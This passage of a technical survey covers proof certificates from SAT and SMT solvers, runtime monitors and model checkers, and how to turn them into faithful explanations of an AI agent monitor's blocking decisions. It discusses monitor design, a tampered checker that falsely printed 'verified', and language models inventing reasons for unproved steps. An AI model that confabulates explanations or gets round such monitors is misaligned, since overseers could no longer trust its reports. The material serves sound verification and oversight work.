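DRAT, the older format, lists the same new clauses without hints. It is easy to support because a solver can write each clause to the proof file as it learns it. From 2014 on, DRAT was the only format that the annual SAT competitions accepted. However, the checker has to search for the clauses that lead to each contradiction. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, which adds clause numbers and hints. The LRAT checker visits only the clauses listed in the hints, so it can be small enough to prove correct.

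The difference between the formats matters even more for explanations. A complete DRAT proof for the refund is the single line "0", the empty clause. This validly certifies the block but mentions no rule or fact. A DRAT checker will find some contradiction, but which one depends on the checker. drat-trim can convert DRAT into LRAT, and the solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT directly, so a developer who wants reasons can have the solver record them.

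Both formats also contain lines that delete clauses the proof no longer needs, which keeps memory use low. They also allow RAT steps, which add clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones. These steps are safe because they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose the rules treat two managers alike and require one of them to approve. A solver may add the clause "if anyone approves, the first manager does", since swapping the two managers would not affect whether a solution exists. This clause is false as a statement about the shop's policy, and a narrator that presented it as a consequence of the rules would mislead the reader. Solver settings can avoid the problem. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) ran CaDiCaL with one technique switched off, and the solver's refutations then contained no RAT steps.

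### Rules that count

Counting constraints are clumsy to express as clauses. "At least five of the ten managers must approve" means that every group of six managers contains at least one who approves. Writing this directly as clauses takes 210 of them, one for each group of six. With variables that are 0 or 1, the single inequality p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≥ 5 expresses the same constraint.

VeriPB is a proof format for such pseudo-Boolean constraints. Ordinary clauses fit into it as well: at least one alternative has to be true, so the alternatives must add up to at least 1. The card proof then becomes a sum of three inequalities:

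- clause 4: a ≥ 1
- clause 1: (1 − a) + m ≥ 1
- clause 5: 1 − m ≥ 1

Adding the three constraints cancels the variables and leaves 2 ≥ 3, which is false. In the syntax that *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) documents, this proof step is "pol 4 1 + 5 + ;", and its result gets the number 9. A later line, "conclusion UNSAT : 9;", identifies constraint 9 as the contradiction.

*Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) explains why solver developers wanted this format. Some solvers detect that a group of clauses expresses a count, or a condition on whether a sum is odd or even, and reason about the group as a whole. Translating that reasoning into DRAT can add a prohibitive amount of work, while VeriPB can express it directly. VeriPB can also keep a counting rule as one constraint in the proof, which makes the rule easier to match with a sentence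 in the policy.

### Arithmetic and the SMT formats

In the clauses above, g was given as true. An SMT solver can work from the amount itself. Rule 2 becomes "the refund is not allowed, or the amount is at most 100, or a manager has approved". The question and the missing approval rule out two of the three alternatives, which leaves "amount ≤ 100". The order record gives "amount ≥ 180".

A Farkas certificate proves that these two constraints conflict. It consists of one number per constraint, by which the checker multiplies that constraint before adding them all up. Here both numbers are 1:

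1 × (−amount ≤ −180)
1 × (amount ≤ 100)
sum: 0 ≤ −80

The sum is false, so the constraints cannot both hold. The 80 is also the number of dollars by which the refund exceeds the limit. In general, for constraints of the form cᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the certificate is a list of numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

Σ λᵢcᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ < 0.

If two identical items must together bring a refund of at least $180, and each may bring at most $80, the constraints on the refund per item, x, are 2x ≥ 180 and x ≤ 80. Multiplying the first constraint by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives the false statement 0 ≤ −20. Such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints over the real numbers conflict. Proofs over the integers can need extra steps, because an equation such as 2x = 1 has a real solution but no integer solution.

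An SMT proof combines arithmetic steps like this one with the kind of reasoning in a SAT proof. In Alethe, a format that grew out of the solver veriT, the approval proof could look like this:

```
(assume rule2 (or (not allowed) (<= amount 100.0) approved))
(assume question allowed)
(assume amount_fact (>= amount 180.0))
(assume approval_fact (not approved))
(step s1 (cl (not allowed) (<= amount 100.0) approved)
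   :rule or :premises (rule2))
(step s2 (cl (not (>= amount 180.0)) (not (<= amount 100.0)))
   :rule la_generic :args (1.0 1.0))
(step s3 (cl) :rule resolution
   :premises (s1 question approval_fact s2 amount_fact))
```

Each "assume" line repeats a statement from the input. Step s1 rewrites rule 2 as a clause. Step s2 states that the amount cannot satisfy both limits and has the Farkas numbers as its arguments. Step s3 cancels each statement against its negation until only the empty clause is left.

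Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, count 103 rules in the Alethe specification. Two of these rules mark what the paper calls holes. The "hole" rule covers any step that no other rule fits, and "lia_generic" covers facts about integers for which the proof gives no hints. Checking a "lia_generic" step can take as much work as solving a problem from scratch.

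The solver cvc5 has its own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), which closely follows the solver's internal reasoning. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that CPC has more than 662 rules, including rules for strings and quantifiers. cvc5 can also write proofs in an older format, LFSC (Logical Framework with Side Conditions). An LFSC checker reads a separate file containing the proof rules and small programs that test when each rule applies, so the user has to trust that file too.

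When Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to translate its CPC proofs into Alethe, some single CPC steps became several Alethe steps, which made the proofs noticeably larger. One CPC rule, which multiplies both sides of an equation by a positive number, would have taken so many steps to express with existing Alethe rules that they added new rules to Alethe instead. SMT solvers still have no common proof standard, so a company that changes solvers may also have to change its checker and the program that turns proofs into text.

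### Which checkers are themselves verified

Several checkers have a machine-checked proof that they accept only correct certificates. Others translate each proof step into a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, whose kernel, a small core program, checks the result.

| Format | Verified, or checked by a proof assistant | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| DRAT | | drat-trim |
| LRAT | cake_lpr, lrat_isa, Lean's built-in checker, Philipp's two checkers | lrat-check, lrat-trim |
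| VeriPB | CakePB, PBLean | VeriPB's own front end |
| Alethe | Isabelle; SMTCoq for a subset | Carcara |
| LFSC | SMTCoq, after translation | |
| CPC | Lean-SMT, for about 200 rules | Ethos |

Unverified checkers sometimes accept invalid proofs. Philipp found that lrat-check accepts an empty clause even when its hints lead to no contradiction, or when it has no hints at all. A checker with this defect could accept the 30-day line from the refund example. The block would still be correct, but the reason would be false and would appear to have passed a check. Similarly, drat-trim parsed −010 as −8 because the leading zero marked it as base eight, and so accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

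Even a verified checker requires some trust. The proof for cake_lpr extends to its machine code, while Philipp's fast checker depends on the Rust compiler. Carcara, the Alethe checker, is unverified, but *PICID* (2025) argues that it still increases trust in the results because it is much smaller than the program whose proofs it checks.

One of Philipp's tests shows the narration gap on a small scale. AI agents had written a checker and proved its logic correct. Philipp then swapped the commands that report success and failure. The altered program still passed verification, because the machine-checked proof covered the checker's decision but not the line of output that reported it. The program then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents later extended the proof up to the point where the checker chooses what to print, and made tampering with the printing code detectable.

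*Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker inside an operating system's kernel. It requires proofs to accompany BPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the kernel. A monitor for agents could similarly refuse to act on any solver verdict without a certificate that a checker has accepted.

### Size and checking time

Proofs range from a few characters to many terabytes. Szeider compared checkers on three LRAT certificates from mathematical problems. The last column is for lrat-catcher, which turns a certificate into a Lean theorem that other proofs can use.

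| Certificate | lrat_isa (verified) | cake_lpr (verified) | lrat-check (unverified) | lrat-catcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 MB | 0.16 s | 3.2 s | 0.83 s | 15.8 s |
| 276 MB | 0.76 s | 12.7 s | 2.8 s | 20.9 s |
| 58.7 GB | not reported | 43 min | 10.8 min | 54 min |

A verified checker was fastest on the two smaller certificates, although it read them in a more compact binary form. Philipp similarly found that on large proofs, the verified checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor thread and about twelve times faster than lrat-check. Proving a checker correct therefore need not make it slow. Producing a theorem takes longer. In *PBLean* (2026), which brings VeriPB proofs into Lean, one problem took about 200 seconds, compared with less than a second for the standalone checker CakePB.

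In 2024, Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Szeider's largest experiment repeated that computation, and lrat-catcher checked the solvers' 174 terabytes of certificates as they were produced, without storing any.

A blocked tool call is much smaller than this, and the card proof is 11 characters long. Philipp's figures for program verification are a closer comparison. Checking 3,726 SMT queries on a laptop took 1,345 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per query, including a test that each query had been translated correctly. The original verification took about as long. A customer would hardly notice a delay of 0.4 seconds, though none of these benchmarks consists of company policies.

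### Missing steps

Gaps in the proofs are a bigger obstacle than time. Mohamed and colleagues ran solvers on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a standard collection, with a 20-minute limit for each, and passed the resulting proofs to three checkers.

| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs accepted | Accepted with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
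| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

Ethos accepted 98% of the proofs it received, but 15% of those it accepted had at least one hole. Lean-SMT depends on a smaller trusted program and accepted 71%. SMTCoq accepted every proof it received, but handles only problems without quantifiers (statements about "all" or "some" objects) and works only with versions of veriT up to 2016.

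Holes are especially risky to narrate because the solver gives a conclusion there without a reason. A language model that has to write a continuous explanation will tend to invent a reason, which would put a confabulation in an otherwise faithful text. In a safer design, the monitor would mark every hole and the explanation would state that the step is unproved.

Unsupported data types cause further gaps. Lean-SMT doesn't yet handle strings, floating-point numbers or bit-vectors (fixed-length sequences of zeros and ones), and Philipp's checkers also give no verdict on strings. Policies often compare strings such as email addresses or names. If a rule only tests whether two strings are equal, a developer can replace each one with an arbitrary symbol, but a rule about how an address ends requires reasoning about the string's contents.

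Solvers also simplify their input before they start, a step called preprocessing. In the refund case, a solver could insert 180 into rule 2, evaluate "180 ≤ 100" as false, and continue with "not allowed, or approved". If the certificate starts only after this simplification, it omits the 100-dollar limit. A customer given an explanation based on that certificate would learn that the refund needs approval but not why. Philipp's checkers guard against this by tracking every step that leads to the contradiction and giving full certification only if each assumption behind it is one of the original inputs.

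Writing complete proofs is also harder than reaching correct verdicts. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI coding agent write an SMT solver for problems about equality. It solved 7,468 benchmark problems, close to z3's 7,500. The solver produced Lean proofs for its "unsatisfiable" verdicts, but Lean confirmed only 285 of them. In 2,244 cases an automatic Lean procedure failed to complete a step, and 1,314 attempts timed out. Janota and Olšák found no wrong proofs, only incomplete or unmanageable ones. They concluded that full proofs seemed to be beyond the abilities of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

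Philipp's agents, which mostly ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did much better eight months later. They extended z3 to write certificates and got complete ones for all 3,726 queries. The tasks differ, since these agents started from a mature solver and designed the certificate format around the queries they had to certify. Philipp notes that the result doesn't predict coverage for other programs.

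### From proof steps back to policy clauses

An explanation has to connect each proof step to a policy sentence or a fact. LRAT identifies input clauses only by number, so the monitor needs a table like the one at the start of this section, in which clause 2 stands for rule 2 and clause 7 for the missing approval. VeriPB also numbers its inputs when they are clauses. DRAT does not list the clauses that a step uses.

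Alethe is more convenient. The input language of SMT solvers lets a developer name each statement, and Lachnitt and colleagues report that solvers reuse these names in their certificates. If the developer names a statement "rule2", that name can appear in the proof, and a program can use it to look up the matching sentence in the policy. When names are missing, Isabelle matches the assumptions to the original statements by comparing them, with some light reasoning if necessary. The same approach would work for CPC and LFSC, where the assumptions appear as formulas.

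A proof checker has to read the current input itself and compare it with the assumptions in the proof. Otherwise, it may accept a valid proof of a different problem. Philipp tested Sundance, a new solver that ignored the commands for adding facts temporarily and removing them afterwards. Sundance could answer "unsatisfiable" because of a fact the user had already removed, and a verified checker accepted the proof. If a monitor used such a solver for one refund after another, it could block a customer's refund because the previous customer's cards had not matched, and the certificate would fully support the explanation for the block.

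Even a complete proof with good names usually makes a poor explanation. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, compared solver proofs with explanations meant for people and found several differences:

- Solvers split a user's constraint into smaller ones. "x, y and z are all different" becomes x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z, and the proof cites only the parts.
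- They introduce helper variables. To handle "x + 4 ≤ y or y + 6 ≤ x", a solver may add a variable that stands for the choice between the two, which means nothing to the user.
- They derive long clauses with many alternatives, while people follow a chain of simple facts more easily.
- They include reasons that a step does not need, like the 30-day rule in the last refund proof.

Bleukx and colleagues turned solver proofs into simpler sequences by removing steps about helper variables, restoring the user's original constraints and dropping unnecessary reasons. They tested this on scheduling problems, faulty models and 100 unsolvable Sudokus. With only basic trimming, Sudoku explanations averaged 86 steps, and the hardest step in each combined an average of 7.5 constraints. A more thorough search for small reasons reduced these averages to 63 steps and 3.4 constraints. An existing method that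 builds explanations from scratch reduced them further, to 37 steps and 1.2 constraints, but was about 100 times slower than basic trimming. They measured only the number and size of the steps, so the results don't show whether people understood the explanations.

*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar difficulty among experts. Its method rebuilds cvc5's proofs as Lean scripts, which become harder to read and maintain as the number of intermediate facts grows. Individual facts can also be needlessly long.

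The 63-megabyte certificate in Szeider's comparison is an extreme case. It proves that ten pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only nine holes. A person can explain this in one sentence by saying that there are more pigeons than holes. The proof in clauses rules out the arrangements through a very large number of small steps, and no summary of individual steps would lead a reader to that explanation. A proof with inequalities is close to the human argument. Ten pigeons need at least ten places, nine holes offer at most nine, and adding the inequalities gives 10 ≤ 9, which is false. A company whose policy limits the number of refunds per customer would therefore get more readable certificates from a format that supports counting.

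## Proof trees and traces from runtime monitors and model checkers

Many policies depend on when things happen. The shop's rule 2 requires an approval before the refund, and Soteria's airline agent must check the flights before it cancels a reservation. A runtime monitor evaluates rules like these on a log that grows while a system runs. Each log entry gives a time and the events that happened then. After each new entry, the monitor reports which rules hold and which fail.

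A user who sees only "violated" can't tell which part of a rule failed, or when. The monitor could return the log as well, but *Computer Says No* (Francalanza and Cini, 2020) points out that the user would then have to repeat reasoning the monitor has already done. The paper proposes that the monitor return this reasoning as a proof. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) does this for rules with time limits, in a monitor called Explanator2. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) adds rules about particular people, files and other data. Its monitor, WhyMon, gives each verdict as a proof tree, which a user can read as an explanation and a checker can confirm as a certificate.

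### Verdicts on an unfinished log

A monitor has to judge a log before knowing how it will continue. One of Francalanza and Cini's examples is a rule that a traffic light stays green until it turns orange:

- After "green, orange", the rule holds.
- After "green, red", it fails. The proof is that the first light is not orange, so the rule still has to hold from the second light on, and the second light is neither green nor orange.
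- After "green, green", there is no proof either way, so the monitor gives no verdict yet.

Francalanza and Cini prove that such a verdict is correct for every possible continuation of the log, so it never has to change. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves the same for monitors in general. It also describes logs after which a monitor can never reach a verdict. For example, no log can show that the rule "every complaint eventually gets a reply" is violated, because a late reply may still come, or that it is satisfied, because a new complaint may always arrive. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable.

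An accurate explanation of "no verdict yet" would be that the monitor has no proof yet, since the outcome may already be certain. For example, "the next light will be red or not red" is bound to be true, but Francalanza and Cini's monitor can't prove it until it observes the light.

As with solver proofs, a monitor's proof may cover only part of what went wrong. If a rule requires that the light is not red now and is red next, the log "red, orange" violates both requirements, but the first light alone is enough to prove a violation.

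### Building a proof tree

The main example for WhyMon is a company policy on publishing files. Whenever an author publishes a file, one of the author's managers must have approved it within the previous seven days. In logic:

∀a. ∀f. publish(a, f) → ONCE[0,7] ∃m. (manages(m, a) ∧ approve(m, f))

ONCE[0,7] means "at some entry from the last seven days". The original formula spells out manages(m, a) as "m started managing a and has not stopped since", because managers change. The log has four entries:

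| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mallory starts managing Alice; Merlin starts managing Bob and Charlie |
| 0 | Mallory approves file 152 |
| 4 | Merlin approves file 163 and stops managing Charlie; Alice publishes file 160 |
| 10 | Merlin approves file 187; Alice, Bob and Charlie each publish file 163; Charlie also publishes file 152 |

Charlie's publication of file 152 breaks the policy. The tree proves this from the top down, with one rule for each logical operator.

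| Step | What the tree establishes | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy fails on day 10 | "Every author" fails if one author fails: Charlie |
| 2 | It fails for Charlie | "Every file" fails if one file fails: 152 |
| 3 | "If Charlie publishes 152, a manager approved it in time" fails | The "if" part is true (step 4) and the rest is false (step 5) |
| 4 | Charlie published 152 | The event is in the entry for day 10 |
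| 5 | No entry in the window has a valid approval | The window runs from day 3 to day 10, so the entries for days 4 and 10 must both fail |
| 6 | In each of these entries, nobody qualifies | "Some manager" fails only if every possible m fails |
| 7 | "m manages Charlie and m approved 152" fails for every m | An "and" fails if one half fails: the approval |
| 8 | m did not approve 152 | The event is in neither entry, whoever m is |

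The checker goes through the same steps. It looks up the events in steps 4 and 8 and confirms that the entries in step 5 are exactly those in the window.

WhyMon reports on events that have already happened. To block a publication, a company could add the proposed event to a copy of the log and evaluate the policy on the copy, as Soteria does with tool calls.

### Putting the tree into words

The tree for this verdict covers only the entries for days 4 and 10, so it supports the explanation "Nobody has approved this file in the last seven days." A language model explaining the verdict might instead write "Nobody ever approved this file," since the policy requires an approval and the monitor found none. That explanation is false because Mallory approved the file on day 0.

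"The approval has expired" is also misleading. It implies that Mallory's approval once counted, but Mallory manages Alice, not Charlie. If Charlie had published the file on day 1, he would have broken the policy then too.

The supported sentence isn't a safe template for this policy either, because the other publications on day 10 have different reasons.

| Publication | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
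| Bob, file 163 | Holds | Merlin, who manages Bob, approved it on day 4 |
| Alice, file 163 | Fails | Merlin was the only one to approve it and has never managed Alice |
| Charlie, file 163 | Fails | Merlin was the only one to approve it and stopped managing Charlie in the same entry |
| Charlie, file 152 | Fails | Nobody approved it in the window |

It would be false to tell Alice that nobody had approved file 163 in the last seven days. A program that writes the explanation therefore needs the leaves of the proof tree as well as the name of the broken rule.

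### Covering infinitely many values

Step 6 has to rule out every possible manager. WhyMon's variables range over all integers and strings, so a tree with one branch per value would be infinite. Lima and colleagues avoid this by grouping values that have the same proof.

Charlie's file 152 needs only one group, labeled "Any" in the interface, because neither entry contains an approval of this file. Alice's file 163 needs two groups for the entry on day 4. Merlin approved the file, so the proof for Merlin has to show that Merlin never managed Alice. The proof for everyone else only has to show that they did not approve the file.

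In general, names that occur in neither the log nor the formula are interchangeable, so a proof that works for one of them works for all of them. A tree needs at most one branch for each name that occurs, plus one for all the rest. The checker can test "everyone except Merlin" against the log in one step because the log contains only finitely many approvals.

WhyMon groups authors and files in the same way when a user wants verdicts for all of them. On day 10, eight groups cover every possible author and file. In four of these groups, the policy holds only because the author did not publish the file. Alice's file 42 falls in one of these four, so "Alice's file 42 complies with the policy" would be true but could wrongly suggest that a manager had approved it.

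The grouping fails if a rule compares two variables. Suppose a file needs approval from two different managers. Two unknown names may be the same or different, so one proof no longer covers all unknown names. WhyMon therefore doesn't allow equality between variables, although it can compare a variable with a fixed value. Lima and colleagues left this extension to future work, and their later paper on the tool, *WHYMON* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel), keeps the restriction.

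The restriction still allows the shop's rule 1, which can use the same variable twice instead of an equality: if a refund for order o goes to card c, then card c paid for order o. Rule 2 is harder to write because the published grammar has no "greater than", so the program that writes the log would have to mark refunds above 100 dollars.

### Choosing the smallest tree

A verdict can have several valid proof trees. Explanator2 returns one with the fewest rule applications, on the grounds that small proofs tend to be easier to understand.

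Lima and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a must have held ever since a moment, one to two time units ago, when b and c were both true. In their log, the rule fails and has at least three proofs:

- In the largest, with nine rule applications, c is missing from all four entries in the window.
- A proof with six uses the fact that a fails at the third of these entries. This makes everything earlier irrelevant, so the proof only has to show that b is missing from the last two entries.
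- Another proof with six is the same, except that c is missing instead of b.

The two small proofs are the same size, so choosing by size might mean telling the user about either b or c. The largest proof is the easiest to put into words: "c did not happen at any time in the window." It is large only because it repeats the same observation four times, and one sentence can cover all four.

The smallest tree can also leave out what the reader most needs. The approval tree for Charlie's file 152 has 11 rule applications. Another valid tree, with 29, proves that nobody managed Charlie on day 4 or day 10, since Merlin had stopped and nobody had taken over. It is larger mainly because it needs a separate case for Merlin and a check of the log for anyone else who started managing Charlie. A monitor that minimizes size would return the approval tree. Charlie would then look for an approval, but no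 approval can count until he has a manager.

The shop would have the same problem if it joined its refund rules with "and" into one formula, because the smallest proof tree would contain only one of the two broken rules. Monitoring each rule separately would avoid this.

### Trust, cost and limits

WhyMon and Explanator2 each come with a checker that their developers proved correct in Isabelle. As with solver proofs, the code that produces the proof is unverified, and the checker confirms its output. WhyMon's algorithm takes 4,500 lines of unverified code, and its checker tests the resulting proof tree against the log and the formula. Explanator2's developers also verified a slower algorithm that computes the smallest possible proof size, and they used it to test the monitor's faster algorithm.

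The checker can't detect events that are missing from the log. If the system failed to record a manager's approval, the claim "Nobody has approved this file in the last seven days" could have a valid proof and still be false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, notes that formal methods exist for monitoring incomplete logs but that nobody has evaluated them on manipulated audit data.

Explanator2 takes little more time than most monitors that return only verdicts. On random logs of 100,000 events, it was about as fast when the rules concerned only the past and slightly slower when they also concerned the future. It used more memory, since a proof can include the entire log.

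WhyMon is slower than MonPoly, which returns no explanations. Lima and colleagues tested WhyMon on a log of about five million entries from a Nokia data collection project, with the rule that data deleted from one database must be deleted from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds, or only about 0.2 milliseconds per entry, while MonPoly took 1 minute and 10 seconds on an equivalent rule. With a more complex rule about suspicious logins, WhyMon barely kept up, taking 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of log. Its graphical interface performs poorly with complex rules on logs of more than 500 entries.

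Lima and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast monitor to find violations and WhyMon to explain short fragments of the log. This would suit an agent's monitor, which only has to explain its verdict when it blocks an action. But the fragment has to go back far enough. If it left out the first entry for day 0, WhyMon would find that Bob has no manager either and would report his publication as a violation.

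Rules about the future must have a deadline, because a proof that something did not happen has to cover every entry in which it could have happened. This rarely matters for blocking, because the decision to block must be based on the past.

The login study offers some evidence that the trees help experts. Lima and colleagues wanted a condition meaning that a user had made no login attempts since leaving a country. They first wrote it as "the user was not at that country", where "at a country" meant that all the user's login attempts came from there. A user who makes no attempts meets that definition automatically, so the condition failed whenever the user was inactive. They noticed the mistake when WhyMon displayed the reason, and they rewrote the rule. However, they are experts in this logic who were debugging their own formula, and they do not report testing the trees on anyone else.

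### Certificates from model checkers

A runtime monitor judges one log, while a model checker examines every behavior that a model of a system allows. A company could use one to test its refund process before letting an agent run it. Depending on the question and the verdict, the program that writes the explanation may receive any of these certificates:

| Certificate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
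| Reachability path | A finite sequence of steps from a starting state to the state in question | A customer requests 180 dollars, the agent splits it into two refunds of 90, and both go out without approval |
| Lasso | A path followed by a loop that can repeat forever | After a request, the manager asks for a receipt, the customer sends it, the manager asks again, and so on without a decision |
| Inductive invariant | A property that is true at the start and that every step preserves | "Every paid refund above 100 dollars has an approval": at the start there are no paid refunds, and the payment step tests for approval |
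| Bounded proof | A proof that nothing bad happens within a fixed number of steps | No sequence of up to 20 steps pays a large refund without approval |
| k-induction | A proof that a property holds in the first k states, and that any k states in a row with the property lead to another state with it | Each day's refund limit copies the one from two days earlier, and the first two are 100 dollars, so with k = 2 the limit never exceeds 100 |

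In the last example, today's limit alone does not determine tomorrow's, so ordinary induction from one day to the next fails, but looking at two consecutive days together is enough to complete the proof.

Explanations can overstate each type of certificate in a different way. A bounded proof of 20 steps does not support "this can never happen", because a violation might occur at step 21. A k-induction proof does support that claim, but only with both the base case and the inductive step. An explanation that omits the inductive step describes only a bounded proof. A lasso shows that a request can wait forever, but not that it will.

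Lassos can also be hard to interpret. According to Lima and colleagues, they often violate a rule for unexpected reasons that point to a mistake in the rule. To explain such violations, the first version of Explanator produced proof trees for lassos from a model checker. Rodriguez and colleagues instead trained a neural network to put model checkers' certificates into words. A later section covers their work.

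### Monitoring air traffic control

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime monitoring to conversations between controllers and pilots. Speech recognition transcribes the radio, a language model turns each utterance into a formal event, and the system adds the positions and movements of the aircraft. The monitor then evaluates rules based on international procedures. For example, if a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to a certain level, the pilot must repeat the instruction within 30 seconds. Until the 30 seconds are over, the monitor reports the rule as "not yet violated".

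To test the monitor's logic, the researchers made 1,495 artificial cases by altering real events, for instance by removing a pilot's response or making it half a second late. The monitor gave the expected verdict every time. They also had people annotate three hours of real traffic without seeing the monitor's output. The three hours contained 12 violations, mostly involving how pilots repeated instructions.

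With the best language model, the monitor found 11 of the 12 violations and raised three false alarms, for a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.79. When the same model reasoned before answering, recall fell to 0.58, or 7 of the 12. The rules were the same in both tests, so the difference came from translating speech into events. Twelve violations are too few for a precise estimate of either rate.

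For each violation, the monitor returns the rule, the point in the log where it failed and the facts that held there, but not a proof tree. If a pilot fails to repeat an instruction, the failing point is the instruction itself, so a user has to search the next 30 seconds of the log to confirm the violation. Explanator2 does produce proofs, but Luvini and colleagues object that these refer to formal facts without linking them to the underlying observations. A controller would probably want both the proof and the recording.

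The recording matters because the system discards utterances it cannot interpret. If the pilot repeated the instruction but the reply was garbled, the log contains no reply. "The pilot did not repeat the instruction" would then follow from the log but be false. "The monitor recognized no reply within 30 seconds" would be accurate.

Luvini and colleagues also replayed two accidents using logs reconstructed from the official reports, so these replays test the rules but not the speech recognition. In one of the accidents, the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew was descending on the controller's instruction although their collision avoidance system had told them to climb. The monitor flagged the descent 31 seconds before the collision. Two seconds later, it flagged the controller for repeating the instruction to descend. It also flagged that the crew had not told the controller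 about the system's command. An explanation that omitted this fact would make the controller's mistake look much worse.

In 2006, Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The monitor flagged the takeoff 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was already accelerating. It had also flagged the controller's takeoff clearance for not naming a runway. The explanation "The controller broke the rule that a takeoff clearance must name the runway" would be faithful to the monitor's verdict but wrong about the controller, because that rule was not yet in force.

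## Choosing which reasons to report

A solver's proof or a monitor's proof tree can omit a broken rule and still contain far more steps than readers want. Before a model writes the explanation, the developer's system should select reasons from the proof or compute them separately. Otherwise, the model's output will determine which reasons are reported.

### From a proof to a minimal reason

The input constraints that a proof uses form an unsat core, a subset that is contradictory on its own. For the card proof in section 3, the core is the card rule, the assumption that the refund is allowed, and the fact that the cards differ. A core can include constraints that aren't needed for the contradiction, as in the proof that also listed the 30-day rule.

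Customers can't change the rules, so it helps to treat rules and facts differently. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) splits the constraints into a background B that must always hold and a set R whose members may be given up. For the refund, B contains the three rules and the assumption that the refund is allowed. R contains four facts: the cards differ, the amount is above 100 dollars, there is no approval, and the order is less than 30 days old. A minimal reason is a set U of facts from R that contradicts B, where no smaller part of U contradicts B.

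The simplest way to find a minimal set of facts that causes the contradiction is the deletion algorithm, which removes one fact at a time and reruns the solver. If the remaining constraints still contradict one another, the fact was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in.

| Fact removed | Facts left | Solver's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards differ | Above 100, no approval, within 30 days | Unsatisfiable | Leave out |
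| Above 100 | No approval, within 30 days | Satisfiable | Put back |
| No approval | Above 100, within 30 days | Satisfiable | Put back |
| Within 30 days | Above 100, no approval | Unsatisfiable | Leave out |

This run ends with {above 100, no approval}. If it had started by removing the amount, it would have ended with {cards differ}. These are the only two minimal reasons, and which one the algorithm finds depends on the order of removal.

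### Reasons and corrections

A correction set is a minimal set of facts that, if changed, would unblock the refund. It must include at least one fact from every minimal reason for the block. The reason {cards differ} contains only one fact, so every correction set must include the card. Changing either the amount or the approval breaks the other reason, so the refund has two correction sets, {card, approval} and {card, amount}.

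The same procedure recovers the reasons from the corrections. A set that shares a fact with both corrections needs either the card, which is in both, or the approval from one and the amount from the other. These are the two minimal reasons. In general, the correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons, meaning the sets that share at least one member with each reason and have no unnecessary members. The reverse is also true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trace this result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s and prove it for explanations of machine learning models, where a minimal reason explains why the model made its decision and a correction set explains why it didn't make the other one. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) has an example with the same structure as the refund, a small classifier with the reasons {1, 2} and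 {3} and the corrections {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The approval answer from section 1 gives a true minimal reason in full, but acting on it leaves the other reason in place. "The cards differ" has the same problem. A fact is necessary if removing it alone ends the contradiction. Belov, Manthey and Marques-Silva (2013) note in *Parallel MUS Extraction* that such a fact belongs to every minimal reason. The refund case has no necessary fact, so no single change can end the contradiction.

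A correction set also falls short of complete advice, because it leaves open what the new values should be. Changing the card to some card C would not help. Nor would an approval that took 20 days, since the order would then be 32 days old. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish sets that merely make a different decision possible from explanations that guarantee it. Their counterfactual explanations have three parts: the facts to change (γ), an altered case y that supplies the new values, and the facts that must stay as they are in the original case v (δ). The guarantee is that

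for every case x that agrees with y on γ and with v on δ, the decision on x differs from the decision on v.

For the refund, γ is the card and the approval, y has card A and a manager's approval, and δ is the 30-day limit. The amount is in neither γ nor δ because an approved refund can be any size. In plain words, this means "Send the refund to card A and get a manager's approval before the 30 days are over."

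### The cost of finding every reason

Finding one minimal reason takes at most one solver run per fact, although each run may be slow. Finding all of them is harder because even one can take a long time to compute and there may be too many to manage (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015, *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*). For example, the rule from section 3 requires five of ten managers to approve. If none has, there are 210 minimal reasons, one for each group of six managers, and 252 correction sets, one for each group of five. Nobody needs either list, because "five managers must approve and none has" covers them all.

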